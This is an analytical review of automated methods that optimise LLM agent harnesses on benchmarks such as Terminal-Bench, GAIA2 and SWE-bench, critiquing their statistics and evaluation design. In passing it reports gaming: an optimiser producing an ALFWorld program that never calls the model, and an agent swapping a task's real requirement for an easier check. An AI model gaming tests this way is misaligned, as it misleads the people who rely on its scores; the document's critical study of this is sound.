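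Lee and colleagues lead with the average gain of 4.7 points over no retrieval. But plain BM25, which needs no search over harnesses, already gains 3.4 points. The optimised harness adds only 1.3 more, or about 37 correct attempts out of 3,000, and that difference could well be chance. Dense retrieval comes even closer to the optimised harness on average and beats it on both Gemini models.

The paper also describes all five models as held out, although the search used GPT-OSS-20B to select the harness. Excluding that model changes the results little, with average gains on the other four of 5.1 points over no retrieval and 1.1 over BM25. So the harness improves results on models that the search never used, but it is doubtful that the search found a much better retrieval method than the standard ones.

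The collection may also contain problems closely related to the test problems. Lee and colleagues removed exact and near-exact copies and inspected some of the retrieved problems by hand. In the revised version, they accept that these checks could miss problems that use the same proof method as a test problem but different wording.

### Ten iterations on Terminal-Bench

The Terminal-Bench run shows most clearly how the proposer uses the traces, because the paper quotes the proposer's notes. The search began with two hand-built harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. Terminus-KIRA was the stronger of the two and scored 64.4% in this run.

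That baseline applies only to this run. Terminus-KIRA scores 74.7% on the public leaderboard with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. The released instructions, which Open Skill Index reproduces, describe a reference run in which it scores 28.1%, because that run uses only the benchmark's hard tasks. The search then reached 46.5% in that run. Scores from these three settings cannot be compared.

In iteration 1, the proposer found that fragments of a marker meant to stay inside the harness were leaking into the model's input. On long tasks, this seemed to make the model stop calling tools. The new harness removed the fragments and broke loops in which the model called no tools. It also used a new prompt telling the agent to clean up its work. The score fell to 58.9%.

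**Iteration 2.** Terminus-KIRA shows the model a checklist, then asks it to confirm that the task is complete. In some traces the agent solved the task early, then spent 15 to 40 more steps checking, because each check cancelled the pending confirmation and brought the checklist up again. The second harness dropped the confirmation step but kept the marker fix and the cleanup prompt. It scored 57.8%.

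**Iteration 3.** The two failed harnesses differed in their code but had the same new prompt. The proposer concluded that the prompt had caused the failures, because its cleanup instructions led the agent to delete things it still needed. Each harness had changed both the code and the prompt, so the effects of the two changes were confounded. The third harness went back to the original prompt and kept only the marker fix and the loop breaker. It scored 63.3%, just below the baseline.

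The fourth harness deleted the two lines of code that cancelled the confirmation. The fifth softened the cleanup instructions. The sixth waited up to 15 seconds for a slow command to print something before calling the model again, to avoid wasting turns. All three scored below the baseline.

In its notes, the proposer attributed the six earlier failures to changes to the prompt, the completion step or the processing of output. In iteration 7, it left those parts alone and only added a step. Before the first model call, the new harness runs one shell command to collect a snapshot of the environment and adds the result to the initial prompt. This was the best harness of the run.

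In the eighth iteration, the proposer combined the snapshot with the earlier marker fix and predicted a further gain of 1 to 3 points. The ninth harness crashed before its evaluation, and the tenth used the same idea again. Neither the eighth nor the tenth replaced the snapshot harness as the best. Zhang told Heavybit that the search typically progresses in occasional jumps, and that many harnesses in between are worse than the ones before them.

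### How good was the diagnosis?

Lee and colleagues present this run as evidence of causal reasoning. The proposer did isolate a suspicious change and test its explanation, as a careful engineer would, but the scores alone give that explanation little support. All four published scores are whole multiples of 1/90, which suggests about 90 rollouts per harness. If so, the first harness passed five fewer rollouts than the baseline and the third passed one fewer, differences that chance could easily produce.

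The proposer also had the traces, which are better evidence than the score because they can show an agent deleting a file that it later needs. A more direct test would have added only the cleanup prompt to the original harness, but the run did not include this test. Following the rule in the released instructions that each harness should test one hypothesis would have avoided the problem.

### The environment snapshot

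The snapshot contains the working directory, up to 20 entries from the folder /app, the installed programming languages with their versions, the available package managers and the amount of free memory. If the command takes longer than 15 seconds or fails, the harness continues without the snapshot. The change adds about 80 lines of code to Terminus-KIRA.

It helps because agents otherwise spend their first two to four turns finding out what is on the machine. On a task that needs a chess engine, for example, an agent that guesses wrong about what is installed may build several steps on that guess and run out of turns before it recovers. According to Lee and colleagues, the new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks, all seven of which needed specialised software, such as bioinformatics libraries or rendering tools. The largest gains were on the protein-assembly and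 path-tracing tasks.

On the leaderboard's scale, the overall gains were small:

| Target model | Terminus-KIRA | Best other hand-built harness | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | 76.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 35.5% (Goose) | 37.6% |

With Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 1.7 points higher than Terminus-KIRA, or about one and a half tasks out of 89. It improved on seven tasks, so it must have gained only part of the credit on most of them or done worse on others. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, it scored 3.9 points higher than Terminus-KIRA and 2.1 points higher than Goose, the best of the other harnesses reported for that model. It is impressive that an automatic search matched harnesses that several teams had tuned by hand for this benchmark. But judging by these scores alone, the new harness may be no better than Terminus-KIRA with Opus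 4.6.

### Searching and testing on the same 89 tasks

The main objection to the Terminal-Bench result is that it has no held-out set. The search chose the harness by its performance on the same 89 tasks used for the final score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that this breaks the usual separation between training and test data, and they name Meta-Harness as one of several methods with this problem. They also object that none of these methods was compared with a simple baseline using the same amount of computation. Their experiments use a different optimiser, so they do not directly test the harness that Meta-Harness found.

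Lee and colleagues are open about this design and give several reasons for it. They treat the benchmark as a "discovery problem", a search for a harness that does well on a hard public benchmark, much as one might search for a better algorithm. They point out that other teams already tune their harnesses on Terminal-Bench by hand. The benchmark is also small and expensive to run, so holding out some tasks would have given the proposer a weaker signal. They also read the harnesses and used text-matching scripts to look for leaked details of particular tasks.

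The comparison with discovery is a sound defence if the goal is only a high place on the leaderboard. It is weaker for people who want to use the harness on tasks outside the benchmark, because a score on the search tasks only estimates how well it will do there, and the estimate is probably too high. By contrast, when AlphaEvolve finds a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps, anyone can check the result, however many attempts failed first.

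A better argument for not holding out any of the 89 tasks is that a single evaluation took hours, and scores from half the tasks would have been even noisier. But Lee and colleagues could have kept all 89 for the search and then run the finished harness once on a different set of command-line jobs, as they did with the nine extra datasets for classification.

The audits help catch the crudest kind of overfitting, such as an answer copied into the prompt. They cannot detect a harness that scored well by chance, because nothing in its code would show it. A search for task names will also miss a rule that sounds general but suits only this benchmark.

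Lee and colleagues also argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, and that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of brittle, hard-coded rules. The first claim seems right, but the second has a clear exception. When Ding and colleagues later tested Meta-Harness for overfitting, it produced the ALFWorld program that plays household games without ever calling the model.

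A later paper, *HarnessX* (June 2026), which presents another system for evolving harnesses, also measured its gains on the tasks used for the search and stated that it had not tested new ones. In the revised version of the Meta-Harness paper, Lee and colleagues dropped the phrase "standard practice" and told readers to treat the Terminal-Bench result as "automated benchmark adaptation", not as an independent estimate of how well the harness generalises.

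The snapshot would probably help outside Terminal-Bench too. Knowing which software is installed is useful on almost any unfamiliar machine, and nothing in the 80 lines refers to a particular task. The listing of /app relies on where the benchmark usually keeps its files, but an engineer could change that quickly.

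## How later optimisers diagnose failures, choose candidates and accept changes

Meta-Harness leaves most decisions to its proposer. Several later systems add more structure, and they differ mainly in how they diagnose failures from traces, how they choose the next harness to revise, and what a change must achieve before they keep it.

### Diagnosing failures

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, use a separate debugging agent to read traces. Their method, AHE, runs every task twice per iteration. The debugging agent then writes a report on why each task passed or failed, and combines the reports into one overview. The proposer reads the overview first, then the relevant reports, and opens a raw trace only to check a claim.

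One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to rebuild a database from a damaged log of recent changes. With the initial harness, one of two rollouts passed. In the other, the model guessed the missing rows from a pattern, overlooked changes to existing rows, and checked only the number of rows before finishing. The debugging agent grouped this run with others in which the model replaced the real requirement with an easier check. The proposer's next version added eight general rules, four of which applied to this task.

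The proposer can edit seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, settings for sub-agents, and middleware, which is code that runs before or after a model call or tool call. For each edit, it must record the evidence, the suspected cause, and which tasks the edit should fix or might break. After the next round of rollouts, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work.

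These records give a rare measure of how accurate a proposer's diagnoses are. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 34% improved, and its predictions covered 51% of all the tasks that improved. Random guesses would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. It was much worse at predicting which tasks would get worse. Only 12% of the tasks it marked as at risk got worse, and it had marked only 11% of all the tasks that got worse. This was about twice as good as guessing. Edits therefore need testing even when the diagnosis behind them is convincing.

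Lin and colleagues ran one search of ten iterations, with GPT-5.4 as target model, debugger and proposer. The initial harness had only one tool, which ran shell commands. Pass@1 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successes in 178 rollouts. Codex scored 71.9%. As with Meta-Harness, the search and the final score used the same tasks. AHE also returns the best version it has measured, so luck probably explains some of the gain.

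Because AHE started from a plain harness, its gains also look more independent than they were. During the first iteration, another agent searched the web for the methods of leading Terminal-Bench agents, including their prompts and code, and wrote them up for the proposer. Some of the gains may therefore have come from other teams' engineering rather than from the traces.

On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness scored 75.6% and the initial one 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500, but the finished harness used 12% fewer tokens. With other models or reasoning settings, it gained 2.3 to 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench, but the search had used the same tasks. Independent researchers have since tested AHE more strictly.

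*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) learns from small batches of tasks, as GEPA does. One agent diagnoses the failures and edits the harness in the same session, so that nothing it learns from the traces is lost in a summary. It has to name a suspected cause and consider alternatives before it changes anything. AutoSaddler then reruns the same batch. A second agent sorts the tasks into fixed, broken, still failing and still passing, and records lessons for later steps.

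Park and colleagues emphasise how few traces AutoSaddler needs. On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks on a simulated smartphone, it reached its best validation score after learning from 147 traces, while Meta-Harness used 1,400. But AutoSaddler needed about 1,000 when the rollouts it used only to score harnesses on the validation set are also counted.

A fairer comparison is the number of rollouts each method needed to reach the same score. Meta-Harness reached its best validation score, 61.5%, after 1,400 rollouts, and AutoSaddler passed that score within 391. AutoSaddler still needed far fewer rollouts, partly because it tries each edit on a small batch first, whereas Meta-Harness ran every harness on all 140 training and validation tasks. AutoSaddler's diagnosis costs more, at $14.56 per edit compared with $12.65 for Meta-Harness.

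### Choosing which harness to revise

As GEPA does for prompts, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessFlow*, sometimes revise a harness other than the best one, and they use a formula to make the choice. HarnessFlow arranges its harnesses in a tree, with the initial harness at the root and each new harness as a child of the one it revises. At each attempt it takes the five harnesses with the highest validation scores, or all of them if there are fewer, and picks harness i at random with probability

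$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+d_i)^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j (1+d_j)^{-\alpha}}$$

Here qᵢ is the validation score of harness i, dᵢ is its number of children, and the sums run over the shortlist. The first fraction gives more weight to harnesses with high scores, especially when τ is small. The second gives more weight to harnesses that the search has seldom revised. Hong and colleagues set ε to 0.35 and α to 1, and based τ on the statistical error of the validation scores.

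In an invented example, a search has made four attempts. Harnesses B and C revise the initial harness A, while D and E revise B. The value of τ is 0.05.

| Harness | Validation score | Children | First fraction | Second fraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (initial) | 60% | 2 | 7.0% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| B | 70% | 2 | 52.1% | 9.1% | 37.0% |
| C | 65% | 0 | 19.2% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| D | 65% | 0 | 19.2% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
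| E | 55% | 0 | 2.6% | 27.3% | 11.2% |

Only differences between scores matter in the first fraction, so A can have a weight of 1. B scores 0.10 higher than A, which is 2τ, so its weight is e², or 7.39. C and D each have a weight of 2.72, and E has 0.37. The total is 14.19, so B's share is 7.39 / 14.19 = 52.1%. In the second fraction, A and B each have a weight of 1/3 and the others each have a weight of 1, so B's share is 9.1%. B's probability is therefore 0.65 × 52.1% + 0.35 × 9.1% = 37.0%.

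E is more likely to be picked than A, despite its lower score, because the search has already revised A twice. Suppose the draw picks C, and the coding agent turns it into a new harness, F, that scores 68%. F joins the tree as a child of C, and E drops off the shortlist. C now has one child, so its weight in the second fraction falls from 1 to 1/2.

Hong and colleagues call this Monte Carlo tree search, but it only loosely resembles the methods of that name, which are best known from programs that play board games. In HarnessFlow each harness keeps its own measured score, whereas the usual version values a position by the average of all the results below it, so a good descendant raises the value of its ancestors.

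The formula determines only where a revision starts. The coding agent can still read the code and traces of every branch, and it has a library of 21 ready-made modules for jobs such as memory and control flow.

The main experiment used GPT-5.4 mini as the target model and Codex with GPT-5.5 as the proposer. Each search started from the benchmark's own reference agent and had 15 attempts. The selected harness then ran five times on a held-out set of 186 to 210 tasks.

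| Benchmark | Kind of task | Initial | Meta-Harness | HarnessFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench | Customer service | 64.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| AppWorld | Tasks across several apps | 72.0% | 76.8% | 80.8% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.8% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Research questions | 72.4% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 67.1% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Programming | 28.3% | 30.1% | 32.5% |

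HarnessFlow's mean is 69.48%, 10.89 points above the initial harnesses and 3.95 above Meta-Harness. The comparison with Meta-Harness is better controlled than most in this field, because both methods had the same initial harnesses, coding agent and number of attempts. But Meta-Harness apparently did not have the module library. Hong and colleagues also ran HarnessFlow without the library on three benchmarks, and its lead over Meta-Harness on those fell from 4.5 points to 2.9.

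The five runs also repeat only the final test, not the search, so they do not show how much the result depends on a lucky search. When Hong and colleagues repeated both searches with the stronger GPT-5.4 as the target model, HarnessFlow led by 1.9 points on three benchmarks, compared with 4.8 points on the same three with GPT-5.4 mini.

On SWE-bench Verified, the chosen harness gained 11.6 points on the validation set but 8.3 on the held-out one. One of its additions retrieves information from the repository's history. This is a sensible tool for programming, but using it on this benchmark requires checking that the history stops before the commit that fixed the issue.

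In HarnessFlow every harness has a single parent, so the tree itself cannot join two good branches. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from Monet, a Salesforce agent, keeps a population of harnesses and tries to merge those that solve different tasks. On TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, four specialised harnesses each solved between 24 and 27 of 41 held-out tasks, and the merged harness solved 28.

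The initial harness had solved 25 tasks, so the gain from 61.0% to 68.3% is three tasks, and each task was attempted once. During the same search, the score on a subset of the training tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%.

DarwinX's larger gains are harder to interpret:

- **Terminal-Bench 2.1.** With GPT-5.5 and five runs, the score rose from 75.5% to 83.2% on the same 89 tasks as the search. But the initial harness ran at the model's default reasoning effort and the final one at high effort. Terminus 2 scored only 78.0% at a still higher effort, so effort may not explain the whole gain, but the missing test is the initial harness at high effort.
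- **WebArena-Infinity.** On 1,260 held-out browser tasks, with one attempt at each, the score rose from 43.5% to 93.0%. Monet was originally a coding agent, which made for a weak start. Browser Use, a harness made for browsing, scored 86.1% with the same model. DarwinX rejected every merge in this search, so merging contributed nothing.
- **SWE-bench Verified.** The harness from the Terminal-Bench search scored 84.2% in one attempt per task, 3.4 points above a different reference harness. That comparison does not measure a gain over Monet's initial harness.

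### Accepting a change

The systems also disagree about how much evidence a change needs.

| System | What happens to a new version |
|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Every version stays available, and the best on the search set wins |
| HarnessFlow | Every version that runs stays available, and the best on the validation set wins |
| AHE | An edit stays unless the next round shows that it did not work |
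| DarwinX | A version must gain more than it loses against its parent, keep its losses under a limit, and pass a retest |
| Self-Harness | An edit must raise the score on one set of tasks without lowering it on another |
| AutoSaddler | An edit must improve its own batch before it runs on the validation set, and the best on that set wins |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, a different team from DarwinX's, use the same model as target and proposer. Each round has three steps:

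1. **Weakness mining.** The system groups failed traces by what the tests rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit lay behind it.
2. **Proposal.** The model, running in its current harness, writes several small edits. Each targets one group of failures and leaves the rest of the harness alone.
3. **Regression test.** Each edit runs on two sets of tasks, and the proposer sees traces from only one of them. An edit passes if neither score falls and at least one rises. The system merges the edits that pass.

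The search on Terminal-Bench 2.0 kept three edits for MiniMax M2.5. One adds an instruction to create an initial version of the required output file early. Another corrects a formatting mistake in tool content. The third interrupts a run after 50 tool messages and adds an instruction for the model to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step.

The experiment started with a minimal harness, built with LangChain's DeepAgents toolkit, that had a short prompt and tools for files and shell commands. It left out 25 of the 89 tasks because they needed images or unreliable websites, and the agent attempted each of the remaining 64 tasks twice.

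| Target model | Tasks whose traces the proposer saw | "Held-out" tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

The second column of scores comes from tasks that served as a validation set, so it is not a held-out result in the usual sense. The proposer never saw the traces from those tasks, but the acceptance rule used their scores. The rule also rejects any edit that lowers either score, so it is unsurprising that every final harness improved on both.

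The percentages fit a "held-out" set of only 21 tasks, so the gains amount to nine, six and six extra successes in 42 attempts. With so few tasks, many useless edits pass the test. An edit with no effect passes more than a quarter of the time, because each score stays level or rises by chance about half the time.

Some of the improvement is probably real because the gains are so large, especially since the starting point was so plain. Zhang and colleagues also found gains on the equivalent sets for SWE-bench Verified (1.5 to 21.2 points) and AppWorld (9.4 to 36.7 points).

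Merging is also risky because Self-Harness adopts the merged harness without first testing the edits together. In AHE, the new memory, tools and middleware raised the initial score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when Lin and colleagues added each one alone. The complete harness gained only 7.3 points, compared with 11.1 for the separate gains combined. Several additions made the model repeat similar final checks, which used up time on long tasks.

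AutoSaddler has a true held-out set, and on two benchmarks the test tasks come from different groups than the training and validation tasks. On GAIA2, the search trained on one simulated person's phone, validated on another's and tested on three more. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, the tasks came from six repositories and were split by repository. The 89 Terminal-Bench tasks have no natural groups, so Park and colleagues split them at random.

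The target model was Claude Opus 4.6. Each score comes from one search and is an average over three test runs.

| Benchmark | Initial harness | Held-out tasks | Initial | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | Benchmark's default agent | 300 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | SWE-agent | 237 | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | 40 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

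The gains over the initial harnesses are 9.0, 9.6 and 10.0 points. The GAIA2 result is the best supported, because Park and colleagues repeated the search and tested the second harness on 112 of the tasks. On those tasks, the harnesses from the two searches scored 60.7% and 58.6%, compared with 51.5% for the initial harness.

About three quarters of AutoSaddler's gain on SWE-bench Pro comes from Ansible, which is written in Python like the training repository. On Element-web, a TypeScript project, AutoSaddler gained only 2.4 points and GEPA did better.

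The headline gain on Terminal-Bench is four tasks out of 40. Park and colleagues tested two harnesses from that search, one from iteration 2 that scored 45.0% and one from iteration 34 that scored 50.0%, and the headline gain is for the better one. Terminus-KIRA, the hand-tuned harness, scored 47.5%. These scores are far below the leaderboard scores for the same model, so they can only be compared with each other.

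The comparison with Meta-Harness is uneven because Park and colleagues had to adapt it to edit a whole repository and gave it the training and validation tasks as one search set, which left it without a separate validation step. In their test, it barely improved on the initial harness on GAIA2 and did worse on SWE-bench Pro. It gained 6.9 points on average in the HarnessFlow experiments, where it chose its final harness on a validation set. The two studies also used different benchmarks and models, but how Meta-Harness selects a harness may matter as much as how it searches.

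### Which decision matters most

AutoSaddler's ablations give the most direct evidence on this, because each one weakens a single part of the method and repeats the search. The scores are for the 300 held-out GAIA2 tasks, again with one search and three test runs per version.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete AutoSaddler | 62.0% |
| Diagnosis by a single model call | 57.8% |
| No categories or schedule for edits | 56.9% |
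| No validation set or reflection | 50.6% |
| Initial harness | 53.0% |

Without validation and reflection, the optimised harness did worse than the one it started from. Most of the loss seems to come from removing the validation check. On the 112-task part of the held-out set, removing only that check reduced the score from 60.7% to 50.0%, and removing reflection as well reduced it to 44.9%.

Both versions fixed a similar share of the validation tasks that the initial harness had failed, but the version without selection broke more of the tasks that the initial harness had passed. In one iteration, the proposer added a tool for sending progress messages and a rule that forced the agent to use it in place of the ordinary message tool. The share of previously passed tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%, but the search kept the edit because it had no step for rejecting edits.

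The edit categories matter partly for the same reason. They push the proposer to change code as well as text, and without them 91.5% of its edits changed only text. Code edits fixed about as many failures as text edits but broke 8% of the tasks that had been passing, compared with 17% for text edits.

The rule for choosing which harness to revise also had a sizeable effect in HarnessFlow. The mixed rule averaged 79.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.9% using only the first fraction of the formula and 73.7% using only the second. Meta-Harness averaged 73.4% on the same benchmarks, so the tree gave almost no advantage unless the rule combined both fractions. Combining them may help, but each setting apparently had only one search of 15 attempts, so the mixed rule's higher score could also be luck.

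The evidence is strongest for the acceptance step. Removing it caused the largest loss in AutoSaddler, and AHE's proposer was little better than chance at predicting which tasks an edit would break. Better diagnosis added about four points on GAIA2. However, each of these ablations used only one search, and AutoSaddler's two full searches differed by two points on the tasks where both were tested, so the order of the smaller effects is uncertain.

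## What the optimisers change in a harness

Most of the changes that optimisers keep are small and easy to read. They fall into six groups, although one edit can belong to several.

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Information before the first step | The agent spends its first turns finding out what software is installed | The first prompt lists it |
| Retrieval and memory | Every stored example goes into the prompt | The prompt has the most relevant example for each label |
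| Tool interfaces and error repair | A long document loses every part but the last, because each write replaces the file | The harness rejoins the parts from the record of the run |
| Control flow | One model call gives the final label | A second call tests the first answer against similar cases |
| Checks before finishing | The agent submits a fix without testing it | The harness detects that the agent is about to submit and adds a reminder |
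| Wording of instructions | The prompt only describes the bug | The prompt also tells the agent not to edit test files |

The first row is Meta-Harness's environment snapshot. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a more specialised change. The target model got the averaging and overtime rules wrong in a task on attendance records, so the optimiser wrote the correct rules into the harness. On another task, it added a tool for finishing the job, which the initial harness lacked. Lacking that tool would hold back any model, whereas the overtime rules help only with that payroll.

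### Retrieval for classification and mathematics

Meta-Harness wrote its most elaborate programs for retrieval. The cheapest classifier on its final frontier makes two model calls:

1. It finds the five stored examples most similar to the new case, and the model gives a draft label.
2. It searches again for five examples with that label and five with other labels. The model sees both groups and either keeps the draft or changes it.

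Suppose the model labels a description of a scaly rash as psoriasis. The second prompt then contains five descriptions of psoriasis and five similar descriptions of other conditions, such as fungal infections. An ordinary search returns the nearest cases regardless of label, so it may return no evidence against the first guess. If fewer than five examples are stored, the program makes a single ordinary call to the model.

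The most accurate classifier makes only one call, but adds about eight times as much text. Its prompt lists all the valid labels, then gives the most relevant stored example for each label seen so far. It ends with pairs of very similar examples that have different labels, to show the boundary between those labels.

The extra text helps mainly on the law dataset, where this program scored 45% and the one that uses less text scored 17%. There are so many possible charges that the five nearest cases probably often miss the right one. On symptoms the two programs were less than two points apart, and on chemistry the one that uses less text was ahead by four. Lee and colleagues tested the program only as a whole, so it is unclear how much each of its three parts adds.

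The mathematics program uses the keywords and notation in a problem to choose one of four retrieval rules. For a problem about the angles of a triangle, for example, it would choose the geometry rule. All four use BM25, the word-matching formula, and treat typesetting commands such as `\frac` as single words.

| Branch | How the program chooses solved problems for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Combinatorics | Takes 20 matches, removes near-duplicates to leave 8, reranks them by match and difficulty, and uses the top 3 |
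| Geometry | Uses the 2 closest matches without reranking, plus 1 hard problem from a separate index |
| Number theory | Takes 12 matches and reranks them by match and difficulty, with a small bonus for solutions that name their technique early |
| Algebra and everything else | Takes 10 matches, reranks them by match and difficulty, and uses more or fewer depending on how far the best ones stand out |

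The proposer made this program by merging two earlier ones, one with a better geometry rule and the other with a better combinatorics rule. The design is clever, but it barely beat plain BM25, so some of its finer settings, such as the bonus in number theory, may well have no effect.

### Repairing avoidable failures

Other changes stop the model from failing at work it can already do. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain comes from such changes in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*. They ran the same optimiser on real software bugs in eight programming languages with three target models, each of which also served as its own proposer. Every search used 20 tasks and three rounds, and started from a short prompt and one shell tool. The table gives held-out scores averaged over the eight languages, and includes mini-SWE-agent, a hand-built harness, for comparison.

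| Target model | Initial harness | mini-SWE-agent | Optimised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.3% | 52.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.5% | 36.1% | 34.8% |

With DeepSeek, the hand-built harness does nearly as well as the optimised one, so most of the gain comes from starting with a very basic harness. The test sets also seem smaller than the 50 tasks with three attempts each that the paper describes. The published percentages fit 26 to 35 tasks per language, mostly with two attempts.

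In the search for C++ with Haiku, the optimiser repaired a conflict between the model's tests and the grader's. The initial harness solved 10% of the search tasks. In 16 of the 18 failures that the proposer examined, the model had fixed the bug correctly but had also added its own tests to the project's test files. When the grader tried to put its hidden tests into the same files, the changes conflicted and no test ran.

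In the first round, the proposer added an instruction never to modify test files, and the search score rose to 62.5%. In the second, it wrote the reminder shown in the table at the start of this section. Before each model call, a short function scans the last six messages for phrases such as "git diff" or "the fix is complete". If it finds one but no sign of a test run, it adds a reminder to build the project and run the failing test. The function is crude, since even the word "running" counts as a sign of a test run. The score rose to 72.5%, a gain of only two tasks in 20. The third round brought no improvement, so the search kept the second version, which scored 87.1% on held-out tasks, up from 12.9%.

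Across all languages and models, the optimised harnesses did better than the initial ones in 256 cases, counting each held-out task once per model. In 81% of these cases, the model's original submission had touched a test file, and in another 7% it had stopped the tests from building. Yang and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly corrects errors of execution and does not make the model better at understanding bugs. The results without gains fit this explanation, since GPT-5 mini seldom made these errors and all three models made few of them in Python, where no harness improved results.

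The 88% probably overstates how often editing a test file caused a failure, because a submission can edit one and fail for another reason. The bigger problem is that editing a test file causes failure only because of how this benchmark grades submissions, and Yang and colleagues accept that this partly explains the size of the gain. In ordinary work, developers usually want new tests with a bug fix, so a harness that forbids them could be worse than the initial one.

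Yang and colleagues also tested whether the optimiser could learn a new fact about its environment. They made the tests fail with an error message that stated the fix. The optimiser never recorded the fix, and instead wrote its usual advice about checking one's work. The payroll example shows that a search can pick up specific facts, but this search was much better at instilling good general habits.

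Hugging Face's case study *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) found similar failures outside programming, in legal work. It applied the Meta-Harness loop to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a benchmark of legal documents, such as memos and contracts. The search used 24 tasks, with three attempts at each. The final test used another 100 tasks, and the loop rejected any iteration in which the proposer had read them.

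The target model often wrote a sound document but saved it under the wrong name or in the wrong folder, so it was not graded. Code that put documents in the right place raised the search score from 72.8% to 79.2%, the largest gain in the search. The repair for overwritten files was needed in only two of 72 saved runs, but it raised their scores from 46.5% to 92.1% and from 38.5% to 91.2% without another model call.

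On the 100 held-out tasks, the share of grading criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, but the number of tasks that met every criterion rose only from zero to five. A new version had to beat the best so far by one point, and Hugging Face's estimate of the noise implies that a useless change would pass roughly one time in five. Some of the accepted changes may therefore do nothing, but the held-out gain of almost 17 points is too large to be luck.

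Five of the six best harnesses came from changes to code rather than prompts. But the proposer tried 14 code-only versions and only four prompt-only ones, so this does not show that code is the better thing to change. Two of the four prompt-only versions became the best harness found up to that point.

### Wording

Optimisers often change several instructions at once, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one of them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, the first revision changed 4.3 of a prompt's five sections on average, and later revisions changed 1.3.

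Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for patterns in 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2. They compared revisions that added some feature with revisions that did not, and adjusted for differences in the earlier prompts, such as length. Four patterns survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

| What the revision added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
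|---|---|---|
| Directions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Instructions to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Irrelevant or badly organised material | Step-by-step procedures | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step procedures | +6.2 points |

These are associations, so the wording may not have caused the differences. For instance, an optimiser tends to add "make sure to" when a prompt is already failing. The mathematics result also comes mostly from one easy dataset, MultiArith, and average accuracy on the mathematics tasks started at 97%, which leaves far more room to fall than to rise.

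The third pattern is even weaker. GPT-4o rated how much irrelevant material each prompt contained, and Gong and Wen used word count to check its ratings. The check gave the opposite result, with prompts that grew longer gaining 9.7 points more than the others on the same tasks.

The result on brevity is at least plausible, since an instruction to be concise could cut short the reasoning a logic problem needs. But the study gives little support for any general rule about wording. A "do not" instruction produced the largest gain in the C++ search, because it addressed a specific error the model kept making.

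### Whether a larger harness is better

Optimisers mostly add to a harness, which gives the model more to read and choose from. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of harness growth by giving agents more tools, skills or specialist sub-agents in stages. At each stage they reran the tasks from earlier stages, with everything those tasks needed still available. Their backward-transfer measure is the relative change in performance on those earlier tasks.

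The largest drop was 34.7%, for Codex with GPT-5 when the number of sub-agents grew. The largest drops for tools and skills were 5.3% and 4.0%. The 34.7% figure comes from a set of 63 very hard tasks, of which the agent solved only about three on average, so losing a single task changes the percentage a lot.

To explain the losses, Ke and colleagues compared the sub-agents that the lead agent used before and after the harness grew, on a second, larger set of office tasks. On the tasks it lost, the lead agent had usually stopped calling a specialist that it needed, and the new specialists had rarely distracted it.

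More tools helped on average. GPT-5 solved 26.0% of the office tasks with only the tools each task required and 30.2% with the full catalogue, but it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. Extra skills made no difference to the success rate.

Every addition in this benchmark is something that at least one task needs, which is not true of an optimiser's guesses. Yang and colleagues tested a case closer to those guesses by giving Haiku's initial harness a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code. After optimisation, the harness that started with the tool scored 9.3%, compared with 22.2% for the one that started without it. The traces showed that the tool took up steps the model could have used for testing and other useful habits. The difference is about seven attempts out of 54, and each version had only one search, so this is weak evidence on its own. It fits AHE's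 finding that several additions together gained less than the sum of their separate gains.

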